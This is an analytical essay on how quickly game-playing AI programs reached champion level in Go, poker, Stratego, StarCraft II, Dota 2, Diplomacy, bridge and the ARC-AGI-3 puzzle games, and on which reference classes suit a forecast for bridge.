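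The data adjustment concerns the human games from which AlphaGo first learned. Brundage pointed out that nobody could tell how much the program depended on them until DeepMind tried training without them. The following year, AlphaGo Zero showed they were unnecessary by becoming stronger without any. Silver has described human games as a practical way to make faster progress early on, so a team in 2014 without such a collection might have taken longer, but it would not have lacked anything essential.

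When Brundage allowed for effort, he considered both the size and the skill of the AlphaGo team. He counted 15 to 20 people, far more than on any earlier Go program he knew of. Silver and Huang were experts in computer Go, and their knowledge guided the design. Brundage argued that we should expect a large team of very capable people to make progress on a hard problem, so the team's success was slightly less surprising than it looked.

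Much smaller teams were also making progress with neural networks. Clark and Storkey (2014), two researchers at the University of Edinburgh, published *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* in the same month as DeepMind's first paper. They reported that their networks consistently beat GNU Go and won some games against Fuego while using a fraction of its playing time. At Facebook, one or two people built Darkforest, and by early 2016 its best version had gained two to three amateur ranks in a few months. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached an even higher rank that January, reportedly also because of neural networks.

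At least three other groups had seen that neural networks could help in Go, which is a problem for the view that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, took during the Lee match. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016) argues that one company with a big insight had leaped far ahead of everyone else, and that it reused Monte Carlo tree search but little of the detailed work in other Go programs. The size of the lead supports him, but the insight that distinguished DeepMind must have been something narrower, such as the value network and the way AlphaGo joined both networks to the search. DeepMind also had more people and machines to develop it.

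### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the size of the jump

Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo won a decade before many experts thought possible. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, prefers to compare the victory with the past rate of improvement. He and Yudkowsky argued about this in September 2021, as part of a longer dispute over whether AI advances steadily or in jumps.

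Christiano argued that Go could improve so quickly because people had invested extremely little in it. He also denied that AlphaGo's first victories were far ahead of schedule. Amateur ranks in Go are about one handicap stone apart, and he estimated that programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. The best programs in 2012 were amateur four to five dan. He estimated that the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four to five stones stronger, with extra hardware accounting for one of those stones. At one stone a year, programs would have gained four stones in four years, so AlphaGo was roughly on trend. But the Fan match came only about three years after 2012, which puts AlphaGo one or two stones ahead of the trend before deducting the stone for hardware.

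Yudkowsky distrusted handicap stones as a measure of progress. He asked how the history of chess would look if measured in pawn handicaps, and whether stones understate the gaps between professionals. Suppose a stone were worth 230 Elo points among amateurs but 400 near the top. A four-stone gain would then be worth 920 points among amateurs and 1,600 near the top, so a leap among professionals could look like ordinary progress. He also thought the rise from five-dan amateur to top professional was enormous for four years, and wondered whether the programs had earned their amateur ranks under narrow conditions, such as particular time limits.

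His other suspicion was hindsight. Someone who already knows the outcome can try one measure after another until the result looks predictable.

Christiano replied that by "stone" he meant a fixed Elo difference, about 230 points by DeepMind's conversion, and Yudkowsky accepted that. The conversion remained doubtful, and Christiano did not fully trust it either. He answered the charge of hindsight by saying that the graph of Go progress predated AlphaGo. Hiroshi Yamashita also lacked hindsight when he extended the trend in 2011 and arrived at 2015. But even with a graph drawn in advance, someone has to choose afterward where to place AlphaGo on it and how much to deduct for hardware.

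AlphaGo could have been close to the long-term trend and still have been a jump. It led the other programs of 2015 by about 1,080 points, or four or five stones by Christiano's measure, which is the same gap he gave between AlphaGo and the programs of 2012. At 200 points a year, his figure for the earlier rate, that lead represents more than five years of progress. The older programs had improved slowly since 2012 and fallen behind the trend, and AlphaGo made up the lost ground at once. A forecaster in early 2015 who used the record since 1980 would have expected champion level much sooner than one who used only the latest few years.

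Christiano agreed that what came next was well ahead of the trend. He took AlphaZero as his example, although the ratings he cited came from the paper on AlphaGo Zero. By those ratings, the program was about 3,200 Elo points stronger than the best of 2012. That gain would take 16 years at 200 points a year, but DeepMind achieved it in five, putting it 11 years ahead. He subtracted at least two years for better hardware during play, and some more because ratings from games between related programs exaggerate differences at the top. That left seven to nine years, but his final estimate was about ten.

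Earlier in the same conversation he had suggested five or six. His estimate nearly doubled without any new evidence from the games, so it has a wide margin of error.

Christiano's calculation shows that AlphaGo's first wins did not require a large departure from the long-run trend, if Elo differences mean roughly the same thing at different levels of play. He did not measure how much of the progress came from new investment. Yudkowsky's objections to the unit and the graph received reasonable answers, but he was right that a single company could rapidly pull far ahead, and Christiano's own ten-year figure supports this. They disagreed less about the facts of Go than about how often to expect such cases. Christiano thought jumps were rare in fields that already attracted heavy investment, and Go had not been one of those fields.

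### Does low investment explain the speed?

A hypothetical example illustrates Christiano's explanation. Suppose better computers and methods raise what a well-funded team could achieve by 200 Elo points a year, but the small teams in a neglected game are 1,000 points below that level. A large team that catches up in two years gains the missing 1,000 points plus 400 from normal improvement, an average of 700 a year. Its progress should then slow to 200 points a year, because it has already closed the gap.

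AlphaGo's first year or two fit this account fairly well, but the next two years do not. DeepMind had already put in its money and people when AlphaGo beat Lee, yet the program then went from near the trend to about ten years ahead of it. Either the initial gap was much larger than AlphaGo's first victories showed, or the new methods were themselves still producing large gains.

Low investment also cannot explain the timing. Go was neglected in the 1990s as well, and Brundage doubted that AlphaGo's methods could have produced a superhuman player on the hardware of 10 or 20 years earlier. If Silver is right that Monte Carlo programs had stalled, a large team in 2010 might have spent its money refining a method that could not reach champion level. By 2014, fast GPUs and the success of neural networks with images had given a new team a better method to try.

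Brundage also imagined the project starting 10 or 20 years later than it did. With the same methods and the later hardware, a program might have gone from amateur to superhuman strength in a single step. The longer people neglect a game while computers improve, the shorter the eventual project may be, so the length of past projects is a poor guide to how long a neglected game will take. Improved methods can shorten a later project too. In 2026 Eric Jang, a robotics researcher on sabbatical, was rebuilding AlphaGo with modern tools, as he explains in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*. He could start from a published design that DeepMind's team had to invent.

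Without DeepMind, a Go program would probably still have reached champion level by about 2020, on a rough estimate. Neural networks had quickly given Darkforest two to three ranks, roughly half of AlphaGo's lead over the older programs. At the old rate of one stone a year, the small teams would have needed another one to three years to match the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, and some further time to reach Lee's level.

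## What happened in games with hidden information, many players or unfamiliar rules?

In chess, Othello and Go, both players see the whole board and take turns, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Poker, Stratego, StarCraft II, Dota 2, Diplomacy and bridge each lack at least one of these features. All six have had focused projects, but programs have clearly reached champion level only in poker and Stratego. In the other four, programs have either won under restrictions that removed part of the game or played the whole game without surpassing the best humans.

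### Why hidden cards are hard

In a game like chess, a program can look for the move that leads to the most valuable position. This is not enough when players hide information from each other, because the value of a decision then also depends on what the player would have done with other cards (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*).

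Suppose a poker pot holds 100 chips and a player bets another 100 in the last round. The opponent can fold, or call by matching the bet to see the cards. If one in three of the player's bets is a bluff, an opponent who calls wins 200 chips a third of the time and loses 100 otherwise, so calling breaks even on average. If half the bets are bluffs, calling gains 50 on average, so the opponent should always call, and every bluff will fail. If the player never bluffs, the opponent can always fold, and strong hands will win only the chips already in the pot. The value of a bluff therefore depends on how often the player bluffs, so a program has to decide how often to bet with each possible hand by considering all of them together.

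The most successful poker programs reasoned about every hand a player might hold. Texas hold'em gives each player two private cards, so there are only 1,326 possible hands. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and there are more than 10^33 possible arrangements. No program can list them all, so Stratego programs could not simply reuse the methods that worked in poker.

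### Poker

A group at the University of Alberta began working on poker in the 1990s, and Tuomas Sandholm started a project at Carnegie Mellon University in about 2004. In 2015 his group's program Claudico played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals. It lost about nine big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes). In January 2017 its successor, Libratus, played 120,000 hands against four professionals, two of whom had faced Claudico, and won about 15 big blinds per 100 hands.

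The organizers dealt each hand twice, with the two sides' cards swapped, to limit the effect of luck, and both players started every hand with the same number of chips. These conditions made the result unusually strong evidence, but they also removed some of the skills of tournament poker, such as playing with a small stack. The Carnegie Mellon project had taken about 12 years. The Alberta group, whose program DeepStack beat a weaker field of professionals in late 2016, had taken about 20.

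Theory offers weaker guarantees for games with more than two players. In a two-player game where one side's losses are the other's winnings, a balanced strategy exists that cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. No such guarantee exists in six-player poker, where two players' choices can hurt a third who has made no mistake. Noam Brown and Sandholm nevertheless reported in 2019 that their program Pluribus had won about five big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. They estimated that computing its basic strategy cost less than $150. The lack of a guarantee mattered little in practice, and after a decade of work on two-player poker, the six-player game took them only about two more years.

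### Stratego

In the board game Stratego, players learn the type of an opposing piece only when it fights one of their own, and they win by capturing the opponent's flag. DeepMind's program DeepNash won 84 percent of its games against experts on an online site in 2022. According to Sokota and colleagues, industry work on the game had by then involved dozens of researchers over several years and millions of dollars of computing, but the best humans were still stronger.

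Sokota and colleagues trained their own program, Ataraxos, by having it play against itself. When information is hidden, this kind of training can cycle through strategies without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if one copy plays rock too often, the other learns to play paper, and the first then switches to scissors. Sokota and colleagues limited these swings with a penalty on abrupt changes of strategy. They began training with a strong penalty and large adjustments, then reduced both together.

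To choose a move, Ataraxos uses a neural network to guess what the opponent's hidden pieces might be. It draws many guesses, giving more weight to the likely ones, and plays out its candidate moves under each. It then shifts its strategy toward the moves that did best. Sampling lets it avoid listing all 10^33 possible arrangements of those pieces.

In mid-2025 Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who had won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Niemeijer had time to prepare between games and knew that the program would not adapt to him. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. If each player had been equally likely to win each of the 16 decisive games, the chance of Ataraxos winning at least 15 would have been about 0.03 percent. Its score of 85 percent, counting each draw as half a win, corresponds to a lead of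 about 300 Elo points. That August, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against people attending the world championship.

Training the program cost only a few thousand dollars. The length of the effort is hard to determine because the start dates of both projects are unclear. The program reached champion level less than three years after DeepMind's publication in December 2022, or perhaps five years or more after DeepMind began its own work. DeepMind had far more money and people than Sokota and colleagues, so resources alone do not explain which team succeeded.

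Results in two lesser-known games suggest that hidden information had become a much smaller obstacle by the middle of the 2020s. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares to which their own pieces can move. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports that the program Obscuro won 16–4 against the top player on Chess.com's rating list in August 2024. Each side had three minutes plus two seconds per move, which favored the program. The online strategy game Generals.io also hides most of the map. By September 2026 an agent had won 189 of 256 games against the player its community considers the best ever, a lead of about 180 Elo points, according to *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Neither game has a large professional scene, so the human standard was probably lower than in poker.

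### StarCraft II and Dota 2

In StarCraft II, two players build bases and armies in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. A program has to plan many minutes ahead while choosing among a vast number of possible commands. It can also win without better strategy, because a computer can give orders faster and more precisely than a person.

DeepMind announced its StarCraft II project in November 2016. In December 2018 its program AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each, though neither was the world's best. All ten games were played on one map with only one of the game's three races. AlphaStar could also take in everything visible on the map at once, while a human has to move a camera. A version that had to use the camera lost a live game to one of the two professionals the following month.

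DeepMind then restricted the program's view and rate of commands to make the contest fairer, and trained it to play all three races. In October 2019 it reported in *Nature* that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of players on the official ladder, which means that 200 people on a ladder of 100,000 could still be better. After three years, AlphaStar had come close to champion level but had not reached it, although Plaat, in a preface written in 2020, lists StarCraft with chess and Go among games that machines play at the highest level.

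Dota 2 is also played in real time, between two teams of five. Each player controls one character, and teammates have to coordinate their attacks. OpenAI began its project in November 2016 and won one-on-one games against professionals in the summer of 2017. Its system for team play, OpenAI Five, lost two games to professional teams in August 2018. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none.

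That match took place in a reduced version of the game, in which both teams had to choose from 17 of the 117 heroes then in Dota 2. There are about 4.9 million ways to fill two teams of five from 17 heroes, compared with about 2 × 10^16 from 117. Learning how heroes combine is a large part of a professional team's skill. The program also received data about the state of the game directly instead of reading the screen.

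OpenAI Five beat OG 2–0, which an equally strong team would do a quarter of the time. OpenAI also let the public play against the system for a few days, and it won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 games. Most of those opponents were much weaker than OG, but they had many chances to find a flaw and rarely did. OpenAI Five was probably at champion level in the restricted game about two and a half years after the project began, but nobody tested it at that level in the full game.

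### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private before each turn, then reveal their orders at the same time. Agreements aren't binding, but a player who trusts nobody will usually lose, because one country is too weak to advance alone.

Self-play is less useful in Diplomacy than in Go. A program that trains only with copies of itself may learn ways of cooperating that no human partner shares. The program also has to write messages that people understand and believe. Researchers at Meta began working on the game in about 2019, at first on a version without negotiation. Their program Cicero, which they described in *Science* in November 2022, used one component to predict the other players' moves and plan its own, and a language model to write messages consistent with the plan.

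Cicero played 40 games against 82 different people in an anonymous online league. It averaged 25.8 percent of the points, while its opponents averaged 12.4 percent. An equal split among seven players would give each 14.3 percent. Cicero finished second among the 19 participants who played at least five games.

These games allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, which limited how elaborate the diplomacy could get. The league had some very good players, but it was not a contest among the world's best. The result is good evidence that Cicero was a strong player in fast games, but little evidence about its chances against a champion with a day to negotiate each turn. Meta took about three years to reach that point.

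### Bridge

In bridge, two pairs of players compete, and each player starts with 13 cards that nobody else can see. The pairs first bid against each other on how many tricks (rounds of four cards) they will try to win. Players also use bids to tell their partners about their hands, and opponents are entitled to know what the bids mean. In the card play that follows, the winner of the bidding, called the declarer, plays both their own cards and their partner's, which lie face up on the table.

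In bridge, programs became competitive with experts at card play much earlier than at the whole game. In 1998 Matthew Ginsberg's program GIB finished 12th of 35 in a card-play contest against leading experts. The French company NukkAI, founded in 2018, staged the best-known match in Paris in March 2022. Its program NooK and eight world champions played the same deals as declarer, against the same computer defenders. NooK did better in 67 of 80 sets of deals.

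This match left out the bidding. The contract was the same on every deal, and NooK did not have to defend or work with a partner. Players share most of their information through bidding, and *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* (2024) describes it as critical to success. As of June 2024, its authors knew of no program that had consistently outperformed top humans at bridge.

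The best recent evidence on bridge comes from games between programs. WBridge5, a conventional program that won the computer world championship six times between 2005 and 2018, is still the usual opponent in research. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), researchers had language models devise algorithms for many games, then played the algorithms against WBridge5 at bridge. The more cautious type lost by roughly 1,250 to 1,400 points per deal. Another lost by about 2,000, partly because some versions kept raising their bids to contracts they could not make. These results suggest that methods which work across many games still struggle with bidding, but they do not show how a specialized modern program would do against human champions.

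### How long the projects took

The durations below are approximate, and several depend on which project counts as the main one.

| Game | Main project and start | Best result against strong humans | Time | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | Carnegie Mellon, about 2004 | Libratus beat four professionals, January 2017 | 12 years | champion level |
| Stratego | DeepMind, several years before 2022; then Ataraxos | 15–1 with four draws, 2025 | perhaps 5 years or more | champion level |
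| StarCraft II | DeepMind, 2016 | above 99.8% of ranked players, 2019 | 3 years | close to champion level |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI, 2016 | 2–0 against the world champions, 2019 | 2.5 years | champion level with 17 heroes only |
| Diplomacy | Meta, about 2019 | second of 19 regular players in a league, 2022 | 3 years | strong in fast games |
| Bridge | NukkAI, 2018 | 67 of 80 sets, card play only, 2022 | 4 years | not at champion level |

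The last column is least certain for StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Diplomacy. Those entries could be wrong if someone has since held a more demanding match that attracted little notice.

In all three of these games, the sponsor ended its main effort soon after a result that made headlines. DeepMind and OpenAI stopped in 2019, when their programs were still improving, and Meta's researchers moved on after Cicero. Another year or two of work may well have been enough to reach champion level. These cases should therefore count as near successes in a forecast of when a program *could* reach that level. A forecast of when someone will demonstrate it should also allow for the sponsor stopping early, because a company can get most of the publicity from a partial win and has little reason to pay for further work.

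The short durations are also misleading, because the three projects that took two and a half to three years stopped at an easier target than Libratus or Ataraxos met. No program had been shown to equal the best humans under full rules in any of those three games, so the headlines alone are not evidence that modern teams master difficult games in about three years.

### Games that nobody has seen before

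Each of these programs was built for a known game. In 2026, general models trained on text, images, computer code and other data became much better at games that were new to them. OpenAI has reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol finished the adventure game *Pokémon FireRed*. The most closely watched test is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 small puzzle games (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026).

Each game, which the foundation calls an environment, is played on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, and must try a few actions, see what changes, work out the rules and then finish a series of increasingly hard levels. The foundation designed the games to be unlike existing ones and keeps 110 of the 135 private so that developers cannot train their models on those.

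The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful human finishes a level in 10 actions and the model takes 20, the model gets (10/20)^2, or 25 percent. At 50 actions it would get 4 percent, and the test ends the attempt at that point. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that finishes only the first three at human efficiency scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 percent. If it needs twice as many actions as the human on those levels, its score falls to 10 percent. A model can therefore have a fair amount of partial success and still score low, and some of a later rise can come from using fewer actions on levels it could already finish.

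When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent on the semi-private set of 55 environments. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 percent by July, and Claude Opus 5 raised the record to 30.2 percent later that month, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the same standard conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9 percent for it under different conditions.

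### The setup around the model

The same model produced both of Astra's scores. They differ because of the harness, the software that sends the model the state of the game and returns its chosen action. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses a long history when space runs out.

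The gap was widest at the "low" reasoning setting, where Astra scored 17.5 percent with the Standard harness and 98.0 percent with the Provider Adapter. The 62.7 percent run with the Standard harness cost about $26,000, while the 99.9 percent run with the Provider Adapter cost about $19,000, presumably because the model no longer had to work out the same things repeatedly.

OpenAI had already made this point in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With retained reasoning and a condensed history, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 percent on the 25 public environments. This is about three times its official score on the same environments, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report as 13.3 percent in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Press coverage compared the 38.3 percent with the model's official 7.8 percent,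 which is not a fair comparison because that score came from the harder semi-private set.

Zeng and colleagues built a harness for this kind of game. It makes a model write the rules it has inferred as a computer program, check that program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, they reported a score of 99 percent on the public set. They reran every game that scored below 80 with a second model and kept the better score, which inflates the total. ARC Prize has not verified the result.

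François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, objects to custom harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as the developer states them and their cost. Early trials support his concern. In one environment, a custom harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 percent, but in another the model scored zero with or without it.

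By Chollet's rule, Astra's 99.9 percent is a legitimate score for the model with its ordinary tools. The like-for-like rise was from 0.50 percent in March to 62.7 percent in September, which is still very fast for six months. The 99.9 percent should not be plotted on the same trend line, because the gap between it and 62.7 percent did not come from progress over time.

### Why ARC-AGI-3 is a different kind of case

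On ARC-AGI-3, a model has to match ordinary people who have never played the game before, whereas Deep Blue had to beat Kasparov. The ARC Prize Foundation gave each environment to ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans solve 100 percent of the environments therefore means that at least two of the ten people who tried each one solved it, not that a typical person would solve them all.

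Astra comfortably passed this standard with the Provider Adapter harness. At its highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 percent of the levels. But these games have no champions, and someone who had practiced similar puzzles for years would set a much higher standard. No one has measured how Astra would compare with such a person. ARC-AGI-3 was never a hard game in the sense that chess and Go were, because nobody compared programs with the best humans.

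The investment also differed, because developers spent enormous sums on Astra and its rivals mostly for other purposes, such as programming and office work. The six months between the test's release and Astra's score therefore do not measure the length of a project, and nobody can say what share of the cost belongs to these games. The earlier ARC tests show the same pattern. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 percent on the 2019 version and 90.4 percent on the March 2025 version. General models came close to full marks on the original within seven years, on its successor within 16 months, and on the third version, with the Provider Adapter harness, within six months. By 2026 their general ability had improved so much that a new test of this type did not stay hard for them for long.

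Developers may have aimed some of their effort at ARC-AGI-3 itself. Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the test's format became public, and The Decoder considers it plausible that Anthropic trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no proof. Guanghan Ning, who maintains a private test of puzzle games called Witness, found that Opus 5 improved on the previous model, Opus 4.8, by much less there than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 when one game combined its rules in an unusual way. If developers did aim at ARC-AGI-3, the rise in scores from March to September overstates how quickly general models are learning to handle unfamiliar games, and part of it should be counted with the results of focused projects.

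## Which games belong in the reference class?

Bridge was still a hard game in 2026, and a forecaster predicting when programs will master it can choose from at least four reference classes. The first contains every game that people have programmed, with time counted from the earliest programs. The second contains only games that had a focused project, and the third contains only games that resemble bridge in structure. The fourth and widest contains funded technical challenges of every kind, including prizes for spaceflight and races for driverless cars.

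### Every game since its first program

Most of the figures for this class come from AI Impacts, which counts the years from when programs could play about as well as a human beginner. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) gives about 38 years for checkers. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, found that StarCraft programs took about 20 years to reach a high professional level. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives dates for limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes.

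| Game | Start | End | Years | What ended the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | a program's rating passed the highest human rating |
| Checkers | about 1956 | 1994 | 38 | Chinook drew six games with the champion, who then withdrew because of illness |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 | AlphaGo beat Ke Jie |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 | AlphaStar beat a strong professional |
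| Limit hold'em | by 1983 | 2015 | at least 32 | Cepheus played a strategy that no opponent could beat |

These figures are less precise than they look. The end points differ from game to game, and chess would take 40 years instead of 49 if the count stopped at Deep Blue's match. The starting dates are even less reliable. AI Impacts infers that checkers programs had reached beginner level by 1956 partly from a demonstration that reportedly raised IBM's share price. Korzekwa bases the StarCraft date on private conversations with people who write programs for the game. His count also starts with the original StarCraft but ends with a different game, StarCraft II, played against someone who had finished about 13th in that year's championship standings. StarCraft is best treated as a censored case of more than 20 years.

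If bridge programs passed human beginners in 1985, a date chosen only for illustration, they would reach champion level in 2015 or later by the Go figure, in 2023 by the checkers figure and in 2034 by the chess figure. The checkers date has passed without a champion-level bridge program, so the forecaster has to rely largely on chess.

A bigger problem is that calendar time mixes neglect with difficulty. Suppose one game needs ten years of serious work but everybody ignores it for the first 30 years, while large teams work on another for all 40. The table would list both as 40 years. If a sponsor took up two new games just like them, one might take ten years and the other 40, and the sponsor couldn't tell from the table which was which. The real cases include a lot of neglect. In checkers, the Chinook project accounted for only five of the 38 years. The forecaster can't simply subtract the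 idle years, because computers and methods improved during them.

### Games with a focused project

Measuring from when a dedicated team begins work excludes most of the years when a game was neglected. The successful projects described so far took between about two and twelve years, so this class suggests that bridge would take years rather than the decades suggested by the calendar class. If NukkAI's work on bridge counts as a focused project that has continued since the company began it in 2018, success would come at any time up to about 2030.

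The time since the first program includes the wait for somebody to invest. A forecaster who uses project lengths instead has to add that wait, unless a team has already started.

Some projects are also hard to classify. Michael Buro's work on Logistello clearly belongs in the reference class. The University of Alberta's computer Hex research group has built programs for the board game Hex since 1999, but it is a borderline case because its members were also trying to solve the game on small boards. Including the group adds a long project with modest resources.

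### Does complexity predict the date?

A forecaster might try to avoid these judgments by measuring how complex a game is. *Two-Player Perfect Information Games* (Tsan-sheng Hsu, 2015) lists the number of legal positions and the size of the game tree for many games. Both are given as base-10 logarithms, so 46 means 10^46. The years in the table below mark when a program first won a match against a champion or, in checkers, took the title.

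| Game | Positions (log) | Game tree (log) | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 21 | 31 | 1994 |
| Othello | 28 | 58 | 1997 |
| Chess | 46 | 123 | 1997 |
| Shogi | 71 | 226 | 2017 |
| Go | 172 | 360 | 2016 |

For shogi, we use the year the program Ponanza beat Amahiko Sato, who held the Meijin title, one of the two most prestigious in the game. A program had beaten a retired 68-year-old former Meijin about five years earlier, and programs may have overtaken the best active players between the two matches.

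Complexity predicts the order in which programs mastered the games better than it predicts the dates. The five games form ten pairs, and in eight of them programs mastered the more complex game later. Othello and chess tie, and shogi and Go are in the wrong order by a single year. A straight line from checkers to Go, based on the size of the game tree, puts chess in 2000, three years too late, and shogi in 2007, ten years too early. A line based on the number of positions puts shogi in 2001.

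Hex is a harder test. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. For the traditional 11 by 11 board, Hsu gives 10^57 positions and a game tree of 10^98, which is more positions than chess but a smaller tree. The straight lines predict that programs would overtake people in 1998 or 1999.

They seem to have done so about 16 years later. *Mohex Wins 2015 Hex 11×11 and Hex 13×13 Tournaments* reports an informal exhibition in which the programs MoHex and DeepHex each won both of their games on the 11 by 11 board against the player ranked fifth on the website Little Golem. If the two sides were evenly matched, the programs would still win all four games one time in 16, and the limit of 15 minutes per side in each game favors a machine. The true date could be a few years before or after 2015.

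In about 2020, *Polygames*, by Cazenave, Chen and colleagues, reported the first win by a program against a top-level human at Hex on a 19 by 19 board. It also reported a win against the highest-rated player on Little Golem. The figures of 57 and 98 describe the smaller board, so they are not comparable with this date. Hsu considers Hex about as complex as Go on a board of equal size, and programs beat a top-level human at large-board Hex roughly four years after they did at Go.

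One explanation for the delay is neglect. According to Hayward and Weninger's *Hex 2017*, the only annual computer Hex tournaments in 2017 were two events with three programs each. MoHex ran on a 24-core machine in 2015 and one of its rivals ran on a laptop, while chess programmers had been building special hardware since around 1980. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) nevertheless refers to "sustained attention from games researchers". The two accounts are compatible, because a few people worked on Hex for a long time with little money.

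Neglect is probably only part of the explanation. A Hex player wins by connecting stones across the entire board, and Cazenave and colleagues point out that a Hex program has no local quantity to add up, whereas a chess program can add up the values of the pieces. Go programs had the same difficulty. If chess programmers had moved to Hex in the 1980s with all their hardware, they might still have lacked a good way to evaluate a position.

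The number of positions overstates the difficulty of Go-Moku, in which players try to get five stones in a row. The game has about 10^105 positions, far more than chess or shogi, but Victor Allis solved it in 1995, two years before Deep Blue won its match. A player who threatens to complete a row forces the opponent to block it, so a program can follow long chains of threats and ignore nearly everything else on the board. Hsu's survey concludes that the game tree matters more than the number of positions for solving a game, but this is weak evidence of when a program will beat a champion.

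Size predicts difficulty much better within one game than across different games. Jones trained about 200 neural networks by self-play on Hex boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. Each step up in board size multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by about seven, and results from the small boards accurately predicted results on the larger ones. He held the rules and the method fixed, which nobody can do when comparing Hex with chess.

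Even then, the measure concerns perfect play. Jones's network took just under three hours on one graphics processor to learn to play almost perfectly on the 9 by 9 board. If the compute needed kept growing sevenfold with each of the ten steps up to the 19 by 19 board, that board would need 7^10, or about 280 million, times as much. Cazenave and colleagues typically got their best results after nine days on 500 processors. That is 108,000 processor-hours, about 36,000 times as much as Jones needed. The comparison is rough because the hardware and software differed, but beating the best humans clearly took far less compute than perfect play would.

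### Games of similar structure

The examples of Go-Moku and Hex support grouping games by how they work. A new two-player board game with no luck or hidden information belongs to a large group, and programs have an excellent recent record at games of this kind. Cazenave and colleagues trained their Hex network on a 13 by 13 board and found that it was immediately strong on a 19 by 19 board and needed only a little more training. Their system also beat the strongest player of Havannah, a game related to Hex that its inventor designed to be hard for computers.

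The cost has since fallen a lot. The programmer hzyhhzy (2025), in *katagomo*, adapted KataGo, an open-source Go program, to dozens of other board games. He claims that it can match the top programs in almost any of them for probably less than $50 of computing. This is his estimate of his own work, and he lists exceptions, including Othello, where his version is weaker than traditional programs. If he is even roughly right, a forecaster should expect a program to master a new game of this kind in weeks once somebody starts training one.

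No group of games closely resembles bridge, but poker, Dota 2 and Diplomacy each resemble it in one respect. Poker has hidden cards, Dota 2 has teammates who must coordinate, and Diplomacy players have to communicate with people whose habits they did not choose. Programs reached champion level in poker, reached it only in a restricted version of Dota 2, and played Diplomacy strongly in fast games. The forecast therefore depends on which similarity matters most. Programs are weak at bidding, which suggests that communication matters most. If so, poker is the least relevant of the three games, although programs have succeeded most clearly at it.

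Judgments of similarity also change as methods change. Neither Go nor chess involves luck or hidden information, but forecasters had reason to separate them while chess methods worked badly in Go. In predictions that Hsu reproduces, Allis and two colleagues said in 1990 that programs would equal the world champion at chess by 2000 but reach only amateur level at Go on the full board. After AlphaZero mastered both games with one method, it made sense to put them in the same class. Even then, players on Little Golem discussed whether self-taught programs could handle Hex on the largest board, and one view was that the problem was intractable. An earlier program of that type had been weaker than humans there.

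### Funded technical challenges

Using funded challenges as the reference class avoids the problem of having too few games. In March 2004 the US defense research agency DARPA held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and none of them finished. Five finished when DARPA repeated the race in October 2005. The Ansari X Prize for private crewed spaceflight, announced in 1996, was won in 2004. The Google Lunar X Prize, for landing a privately funded rover on the Moon, expired in 2018 after more than ten years without a winner.

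For bridge, these cases mainly show that money and a clear target do not guarantee success. They are little help in predicting a date, since the results range from 19 months to never. There is also no agreed list of such challenges, so a forecaster has to decide what counts before calculating a success rate. A games programmer has advantages over a rocket engineer, above all being able to test a new version in thousands of games overnight. Prize organizers also set their own target and may choose one they think is just within reach, whereas a bridge programmer has to beat the best players, however good they are.

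### The reference class problem

Bridge belongs to several of these classes, and the chance that a program will master it within ten years depends on which one the forecaster uses. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek writes in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it arises when we can classify something in various ways and its probability changes with the classification. Many philosophers had considered it fatal to the view that a probability is a frequency. Hájek argues that rival views, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief, have versions of the same problem.

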